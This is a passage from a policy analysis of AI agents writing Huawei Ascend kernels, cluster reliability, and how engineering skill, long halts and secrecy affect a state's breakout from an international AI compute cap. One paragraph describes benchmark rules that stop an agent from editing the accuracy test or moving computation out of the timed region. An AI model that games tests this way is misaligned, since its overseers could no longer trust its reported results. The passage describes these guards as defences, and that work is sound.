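For example, suppose one choice of blocks needs 5 microseconds to load, 4 to calculate and 2 to write, and another needs 4.5, 4.5 and 3. The second involves more work in total but is faster, since its slowest stage takes 4.5 microseconds instead of 5. Working out these times also shows the agent which stage is slowest, so it doesn't waste attempts trying to speed up the others.

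A language model then proposes changes to the code. AuraKernel arranges the ideas as a tree, with general approaches such as "load less data" near the root and specific edits at the ends of the branches. It picks the edit with the highest value of

$$c\,g + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N)}{1+n}} - \gamma d$$

Here $g$ is the speed-up the model predicts, $c$ is its confidence, and $d$ is the difficulty of the edit. $N$ counts visits to all edits and $n$ counts visits to this one, so the middle term favours edits the agent has rarely visited. The constants $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ set the weights on exploration and difficulty.

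After each edit, AuraKernel compiles the kernel and runs an accuracy test that it can read but not change. If the kernel passes, AuraKernel times it on a real Ascend chip. The new version replaces the old one only if it is at least 2% faster, because smaller differences could be noise. The rules also forbid moving calculations out of the timed part of the program. If an idea does much better than the model predicted, related ideas move up the list; if it does much worse, they move down. When a branch stops producing improvements, the agent goes back to an earlier working version and tries something else.

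Finally, AuraKernel stores each successful edit with measurements of how busy each part of the chip was before and after. When a later kernel has a similar pattern, AuraKernel retrieves that edit as a suggestion. The team found that ready-made advice could hinder an agent on Ascend by narrowing what it tried, so AuraKernel builds its own collection from measured results.

The gains depended heavily on how good the original code was.

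| Kernel | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, forward | 20.9 ms | 1.76 ms | 11.90 |
| Normalisation, backward | 27.7 ms | 8.09 ms | 3.42 |
| Sparse attention, backward | 32.9 ms | 26.5 ms | 1.24 |
| Selecting tokens for sparse attention, backward | 20.7 ms | 17.9 ms | 1.16 |

The normalisation kernels were among 14 Triton kernels that became 2.06 times as fast on average. The slow forward version had processed the parts of the attention layer one at a time and left the vector unit mostly idle. Kernels that already moved data about as fast as the chip allows sped up by only a few per cent.

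### What a faster kernel does for a training run

Even a large gain in one kernel may have little effect on the whole run. If a kernel takes up a share $f$ of each training step and becomes $s$ times as fast, the length of the step changes by a factor of

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

The backward pass of sparse attention took about 8% of all kernel time in the Shenzhen team's first profile. Making it 1.24 times as fast shortens the step by about 1.5%. Even doubling the speed of every calculation in that profile would shorten the step by only 24%, because communication took more than half the time. None of these kernel tests measures how well an agent can speed up communication.

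The same institute's *AscendGYM* (2026) is a better guide to how much agents can improve code already in use. It collects 48 Ascend kernels from real training and serving jobs and tests whether agents can speed up the existing version of each. On the first 17 tasks, about 70% of the combinations of model and agent software averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. One task is an operation that takes 8.77% of the calculation time when a small Qwen model processes a prompt. Making that operation 1.2 times as fast would save about 1.5% of the total calculation time. A team could repeat this for dozens of kernels and the savings would add up, but they would not replace the work of arranging a whole training run.

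### Why agents find Ascend harder

*SLAI T-Rex* gives two main reasons why agents do worse on Ascend than on CUDA. Language models have learned from a large amount of public CUDA code, but much less public code exists for Ascend. An agent must also keep the host and device parts of an Ascend kernel consistent, and in a long attention kernel it must remember how these parts connect while it edits the code over dozens of rounds.

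Huawei's engineers have another reason to want AI help. According to *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), new models and number formats now create more operations than people can write kernels for by hand. The benchmark covers 53 operations on the Ascend 910B2 and calculates the shortest time the hardware could take for each test case. Data movement set this minimum in 63% of cases, the vector unit in 26% and the matrix unit in 11%. A good Ascend kernel therefore depends mostly on how it arranges the movement of data, which AscendC leaves to the programmer.

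Gao and colleagues also summarise results from other groups. EvoKernel, which keeps a memory of earlier attempts, raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83% on an Ascend version of KernelBench. Another group trained a model specifically for Ascend. On tasks of medium difficulty, the share for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from 0% to 95.5%, though code that compiles can still give wrong answers. The starting figures are far below GPT-5.5's 96% to 99% on the original KernelBench, but the models and the number of attempts differed, so the chip may account for only part of that gap. The improvements suggest that much of the gap closes once an agent has examples and feedback from real Ascend hardware.

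Zang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison that included some other Chinese chips. They gave agents the same 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms, including chips from Nvidia, Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. An agent called AutoKernel got 87% right on Nvidia and 25% on Iluvatar. It wrote Triton on both, so a shortage of public code in the language can't explain the drop. Differences in the chips and their compilers probably matter as well, and those would remain even if Huawei published much more AscendC code.

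### Figures from the laboratories

Anthropic reports much larger gains on one of its internal tests, in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Its models made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is rapid progress, but the test uses ordinary processors and starts from code with a lot of room for improvement. A large frontier run at 30% MFU could become at most 3.3 times as fast through better use of the same chips, because MFU can't exceed 100%.

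Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers is closer to the work a breakout would require. Applicants had to speed up a program on a simulated accelerator on which, as on Ascend, the programmer manages fast memory by hand and keeps several units busy at once. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, reported in January 2026 that he made it harder after Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants within the time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best applicants within two hours, though people with unlimited time could still do better. Hume's next version used puzzles so unusual that a model's training would help little.

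This result weakens the argument that scarce public code will keep agents from mastering Ascend. The models learned to program the simulated accelerator well, even though it wasn't a commercial chip with years of public examples. But the simulator was small, and its behaviour was fully documented. CANN is much larger, and Yu ran into faults inside it that produced only a numeric code.

AI systems still often need human help with longer tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Many of these tasks had nothing to do with kernels, but if people have to step in that often on well-defined work, a laboratory can't yet leave agents to optimise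 a whole training system.

### Diagnosing a failing cluster

Computers already do most of the routine work of keeping a cluster running, mostly with ordinary programs. Engineers wrote the rules for ByteDance's monitoring software, Meta's tool for hung jobs and Microsoft's system in *SIGMA*. Language models would have to help with what is left, such as silent corruption, slow links and failures that nobody has seen before.

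In 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory published one of the few accounts of AI doing this work, based on its clusters of 4,704 Nvidia A100s. When a job failed, its software removed routine lines from the logs and used rules to look for known errors. It passed anything the rules couldn't explain to a language model. The laboratory reported that this system, together with automatic restarts, cut manual intervention by about 90%. The language model accounted for only part of that reduction, since the figure also includes the effects of the rules and restarts.

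Meta tried a language model on a different problem, finding which change to its code had caused a fault in its web services. It reported in June 2024 that, in tests on past investigations, the model's top five suggestions included the real cause 42% of the time. This could save an engineer hours of searching, but a system that is wrong more often than not should not decide by itself what to change. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one would probably do better at both jobs. But neither account shows an AI system keeping a run on tens of thousands of chips going by itself.

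The methods that work for kernels don't carry over easily to clusters. METR's agent could make 300 attempts at a kernel because each one cost little and gave a clear result. If each attempt to fix a cluster required a 10-minute restart, 300 attempts would stop training for 50 hours. The result can also be unclear, because a fault that occurs once a week may seem fixed after any change. An agent would do better with records of thousands of past failures, but those belong to the companies that run the largest clusters. Even if an agent correctly diagnoses a damaged cable, somebody must go to the machine to replace it.

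### Who gains in a breakout

A state with the best models gains most from AI-written kernels, but its lead shrinks when models have tools for running and correcting their code. In tests by Zang and colleagues, Opus 4.6 got 41% of all 210 operations right in one attempt, and GLM-5.0, an open-weight Chinese model, got 21%. With tools, their best results were 87% and 71%. On the PyTorch operations alone, they scored 92% and 87%. Anyone with suitable chips can download an open-weight model and run it in secret, and its developer can't withdraw it later.

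Further training can narrow the gap as well. METR trained GPT-4o, by then an older model, on 1,200 of the best kernels its agents had written. This closed almost all of the gap with o3-mini on the hardest tasks, though the sample was small. A state could do the same with kernels for its own chips. The cost would hardly matter, since specialised agents in tests by Zang and colleagues used about 5 million tokens per correct kernel, or about $7 at the study's average cost.

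China has the weaker models but may have more use for them in this work. An American project on Nvidia chips can rely on mature libraries, and OpenAI's staff list for GPT-4 includes very few kernel specialists, so replacing them would save few people. A Chinese project on Ascend has to write more kernels and has fewer people who can write them. The earlier estimates were 50 to 150 engineers for a first run on familiar chips and 100 to 300 on new ones. If AI could do half of the extra work that a new chip requires, which is only a guess, the estimate for new chips would fall to about 75 to 225. A project would then need a smaller share of China's estimated 200 to 600 engineers with Ascend experience, but most of the people it still needed would be those who keep the cluster running.

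## What a compute cap or secrecy would change

Suppose a state breaks a compute cap with a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft and about the size of Pangu Ultra or LongCat-2.0. The state already has 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. By the formula for training time, the run could take one month or five months, depending on how efficiently its engineers use them.

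| State of the cluster | MFU | Productive time | Length of the run | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned, fairly reliable | 34% | 70% | 30 days | 50,000 |
| Poorly tuned, fairly reliable | 11.67% | 70% | 89 days | 146,000 |
| Poorly tuned, unreliable | 11.67% | 40% | 155 days | 255,000 |

The MFU figures are roughly those *SLAI T-Rex* reports before and after tuning, and both levels of productive time fall within Cunningham's range for LongCat-2.0. Tuning makes a larger difference here (a factor of 2.9) than reliability (a factor of 1.75). To make up for both weaknesses with hardware, the state would need another 205,000 chips, about the number of 910Bs Huawei made in 2024. In practice it would need more, because larger clusters fail more often.

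### How far to trust the inputs

These inputs are illustrative, but the chip's peak of 320 trillion operations per second is realistic for an older Ascend. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that is the 16-bit peak of the best first-generation Ascend 910, from 2019. The later 910B comes in several versions with peaks from 280 to 400 trillion, and Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion.

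The newer 910C is faster, though sources disagree about how much. CSET found that Huawei had reduced the chip's specifications to match the 910B's, with 24 cores. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts it at 780 trillion operations per second. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each of the 910C's two dies has 24 matrix cores, so CSET may have read the specifications of a single die. With 50,000 chips at 780 trillion operations per second each, the three runs would take 12, 36 and 64 days.

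The MFU figures are less certain because they come from post-training on a much smaller cluster. A good team may also do worse than 34% on Nvidia chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300 GPUs while the run was steady, and 18% counting the slow steps after each restart. At 21%, the run in the first row would take 49 days.

However, the B300's peak throughput is seven times that of the illustrative chip. With the MFU and productive time in the worst row, a cluster of 50,000 B300s would still need only 22 days, so a badly run cluster of the newest Nvidia chips would finish before a well-run cluster of old Ascends.

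### When engineers set the pace and when chips do

The state in this example had already installed its chips when it broke the agreement. If it had to build a data centre first, engineering would make up a smaller part of the delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures of about 4 months for the fastest buildout of a frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale.

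| Starting point | With the best engineering in the example | With the worst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 1 month | 5 months | 5.1 |
| Data centre takes 4 months | 5 months | 9 months | 1.8 |
| Data centre takes 12 months | 13 months | 17 months | 1.3 |

These totals leave out testing the new cluster and post-training the model. They also don't account for what engineers could learn while they wait for the building. Tuning the code on a few hundred chips during construction would narrow the gap further, but some faults appear only when the whole cluster runs.

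The four-month gap between the best and worst engineering is about as long as the fastest construction project. Someone who estimates breakout time from chips alone could therefore be off by as much as if they had left out construction time.

Even excellent engineers can't make a training run short with few chips. A team that somehow combined Pangu Ultra's MFU of about 50% with ByteDance's best productive time of 97% would need 149 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on 5,000 of the illustrative chips. That is almost as long as the worst team in the example would need with 50,000 chips.

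Whether to tune the code before starting also depends on the size of the run. The Shenzhen team took up to about three months to triple its MFU. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a similar improvement saves 58 days, so a state would finish sooner if it started at once with bad code and improved it during the run, as ByteDance did. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the three runs in the example would take 10, 29 and 51 months. Three months of tuning would then save 19 months, and a state without people who could do it might use up the two to three years that the September 2026 proposal sets as its target breakout time.

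Engineers matter most under an agreement that leaves existing chips in place, as the MIRI draft does. If a violator first had to manufacture new chips, a few months lost to poor engineering would add little to the total delay.

Engineering also affects how much time other states have to respond. If they noticed an open violation immediately but took three months to agree on a response, the well-run project would have finished training two months before they agreed. The worst-run project would still have more than two months of training left.

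### Which chips a Chinese breakout would use

China needs Ascend specialists only for the part of a breakout that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. On Nvidia chips, Chinese engineers could keep the frameworks they already know, whereas adapting those frameworks to Ascend takes a lot of work and slows them down, according to *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training a text-and-image model on Ascend.

They would also need fewer chips. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16,200 of them would match the 50,000 chips in the example, and that is almost exactly the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3. ByteDance has run jobs on more than 9,600 Nvidia GPUs, so this would be a moderate step up for its engineers. By the earlier estimates, China would need 50 to 150 people from a pool of 300 to 1,200 for such a run on Nvidia chips, compared with 100 to 300 from a pool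 of 200 to 600 on Ascend.

A Chinese government would therefore have a strong reason to use its Nvidia chips for the main training run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, calls Nvidia's H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China. Huawei's Ascend chips could serve the finished model or help with reinforcement learning, as they may have done for DeepSeek-V4.

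A state that had just broken an agreement with the United States could hardly expect help from Nvidia's engineers, which even Meta has needed. It would also have trouble replacing broken Nvidia parts. Huawei's engineers and factories would still be available, so its Ascend chips become more attractive the longer the race lasts and the more chips are needed.

How serious China's shortage of Ascend specialists is thus depends on the number and type of chips it has when it breaks the agreement. If it has enough Nvidia chips for the whole run, the shortage hardly matters. If export controls have kept those chips out for years and the old ones have worn out, China would have to rely on Ascend. But by then its companies would have had several more years to learn the platform, unless the cap had stopped them from training large models on it.

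### What a long halt does to skill

A cap could last for years, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Their draft would let engineers do a lot of related work meanwhile. Companies could keep serving existing models, so kernel engineers would still write fast code for inference, and reliability and network engineers would still look after large data centres. With approval, companies could also train models with up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

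A run at that ceiling would take about 30 days on 5,000 of the illustrative chips with the best engineering in the example. At the Llama 3 failure rate, failures would interrupt it more than twice a day, giving engineers useful practice in finding faults and restarting. But 50,000 chips would reach the ceiling in three days. Nobody would keep that many chips working on one model for months, so engineers would get little experience of the problems Meta found only above 64,000 GPUs. Serving customers doesn't provide that experience either, because the copies of a model run separately.

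Research restrictions could also give engineers less practice. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says an agreement might ban research that would make violations harder to detect, such as research on decentralised training. He expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If work on large training systems shrank as much, few young engineers would learn it.

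The best-known argument that a halt can destroy a skill is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and so stored and copied. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. People mostly pass it on in person, and it decays without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. A state that later wanted the bomb would then have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

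Their first piece of evidence is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. MacKenzie (1996), who reprinted the article in his essay collection *Knowing Machines*, describes how badly the project's leaders underestimated the engineering. They thought the hard part was producing uranium and plutonium. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that making a bomb would be easy once they had enough plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

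Much of the extra work was in tasks that had looked routine. The scientists had expected the military to supply a gun that could fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was fast and light enough, so they had to design one. They also had to learn how to refine and shape the metal. They then found that plutonium from reactors would start a chain reaction on its own too early for a gun design, and they gave up on the plutonium gun in July 1944.

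The second piece of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi report that designers insisted they still needed human judgement, even though some of their computer programs had a million lines of code. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995.

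The third piece of evidence comes from attempts to copy the atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet designers trying to copy it had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the case doesn't show how much time they spent developing tacit knowledge alone. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

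The usual reply is that such knowledge is permanent. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of American scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves concede that people in a later programme would know how hard the task was, because others had already completed it. Those people could also draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and they might find a simpler route to a crude bomb.

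These concessions matter even more for AI. Serving models on 50,000 chips is much more like training on them than running a power station is like designing a warhead. Engineers have also put a lot of what they know into software that will still run after they retire, such as Meta's tool for hung jobs. A five-year halt is much shorter than two generations, and AI systems still in use could help new engineers read old code.

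But maintaining a system doesn't preserve the skills needed to build a new one. *Without Testing* (Martz, 2014) describes how weapons designers in the United States lost their most important tool when the country stopped nuclear tests and its laboratories turned to maintaining existing weapons. They also lost the regular work on new weapons that had kept up their skills. Engineers who only served old models would be in a similar position. Software that nobody runs also becomes outdated as chips, operating systems and libraries change.

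Attrition could do more damage than forgetting. If 10% of the engineers with large-scale experience left the field each year and nobody replaced them, China's pool of Ascend specialists would shrink from 400, the middle of the earlier range, to about 240 after five years and 140 after ten. A first run on a new chip needs about 200. The American pool would shrink from 1,600 to about 560 after ten years, which would still be enough for several runs on familiar chips. The 10% rate is only an assumption, but the calculation suggests that a halt would first hurt the country with fewer experienced people.

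After a halt of a few years, the delay would probably be months, because the engineers would still know each other and the software. Microsoft needed only about four months to make a cluster of unfamiliar chips reliable. After a halt of several decades, a state might have to repeat much of the original learning. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling a weapons programme's materials and institutions. For AI, the corresponding materials would be chips and data centres.

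### Open and secret breakouts

In an open breakout, a government can take engineers from any company it controls or can persuade. China could bring together specialists from Huawei and Meituan, and the United States could ask for people from its laboratories, cloud providers and Nvidia. The project could advertise jobs, pay high salaries and ask outside experts about strange faults. The main loss would be the work those engineers would otherwise have done, including work on the services their companies sell.

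A state could also leave the agreement lawfully. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements. He considers a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the compute limit and is starting to build the data centre. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction time so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of that country. His calculation doesn't account for engineers. If the outsider's team were as weak as the worst one in the example, the country would need about nine months in total instead of five, and members could give longer notice.

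A secret project would have fewer engineers to choose from. American agencies normally give security clearances only to citizens, which would exclude an unknown share of the country's engineers. Vetting someone for access to the most sensitive information can also take many months. Some citizens would also refuse to work on a project that broke an international agreement, or to disappear from their profession for two years.

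The United States could probably still find enough people. If half of its estimated 800 to 2,400 specialists were ineligible and half of the rest refused, 200 to 600 would remain, and a first run on familiar chips needs 50 to 150. Both shares are guesses. The greater difficulty would be lacking a specific person, such as the only one who understands how a company's network behaves.

Nationality would be less of a problem for China, since most of its engineers are presumably citizens. But a secret run on Ascend chips could need half or more of China's experienced Ascend specialists, most of whom work for a few well-known companies. If they all left within a few months, colleagues, customers and other engineers who see their code in CANN's public projects would notice. A run on Nvidia chips could draw on more people, so the absences would be less obvious.

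Secrecy would also slow down the people who did join, though they would probably still solve most problems eventually. A secret team working on Ascend would have much less contact with Huawei's engineers and with the outside users who report bugs in CANN.

Large secret projects also tend to leak. Fuchs was one of the scientists at Los Alamos, and according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, covert bomb programme in reasonable detail. A simple calculation shows why staff numbers matter. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does is

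$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance is 22% for 25 people, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Real people don't decide independently, and a government may make $p$ much smaller by threatening severe punishment. But each extra engineer needed for a difficult chip adds to the risk.

Even so, a shortage of engineers would rarely be the first obstacle to a secret breakout. With 1,000 of the illustrative chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than four years, even at the best MFU and productive time in the example. Under an agreement that tracks chips well, a secret project would run short of chips long before it ran short of people to operate them. Engineers matter more in an open breakout, where the state can use everything in its declared data centres.

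### Who the verification papers would track

Several proposals for verifying an AI agreement would track people as well as chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses monitoring "hundreds to thousands of experts" in frontier AI, chip design and chip manufacturing. It does not list infrastructure engineers as a separate group. Many would count as frontier AI experts if they worked for a laboratory, but people who do the same job at a cloud provider might not.

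Other estimates also depend on whom they count. In their notes on the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 relevant technical staff, including hundreds who are critical, and say that monitoring could extend to chip engineers. Scher gives a range from thousands, if the count covers only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, if it covers all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

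The earlier estimates for the two countries add up to between 1,100 and 3,600 specialists with substantial experience training on several thousand chips. If companies supplied their names, inspectors could in principle interview all of them, which would be impossible with tens of millions of programmers.

Scher's paper is mainly about restrictions on research, and its definition of a high-risk researcher only partly fits infrastructure engineers. The definition covers people whose permitted work resembles banned research and people with relevant expertise and resources. An engineer who restarts failed jobs may do no research, but a prohibited run could depend more on that engineer than on someone with a new idea for a model.

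Most of the methods Scher lists would work for engineers too. Whistleblowers could report a secret project through protected channels, with rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical facilities. Intelligence agencies could look for signs of unusual hiring. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter a great deal to an engineer in an authoritarian country.

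According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), verification methods that rely on people to disclose violations are cheap and simple, and states could start using them before anyone has developed new monitoring hardware. Large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, any of whom might disclose a violation. But the paper describes the reliability of these methods as unclear and predicts that they will become weaker as AI takes over more of the work.

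That weakening may affect infrastructure engineers later than researchers. The paper lists staff who build or maintain data centres among the people a project might still need after AI had automated much of the other work. If so, a verification system that monitored only model designers would lose track of a project just as the people running its clusters became its largest remaining group of staff.

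Tracking these engineers would still produce weak evidence by itself. Under the MIRI draft, keeping 50,000 chips running is a legal and ordinary job as long as the chips serve existing models, and inspectors can't tell what the chips are computing from where an engineer works. A group of specialists suddenly changing employers would be stronger evidence, though they may have moved only for better pay. Inspectors would need to compare such moves with records of chip use and decide how much surveillance people should accept for having a useful skill.
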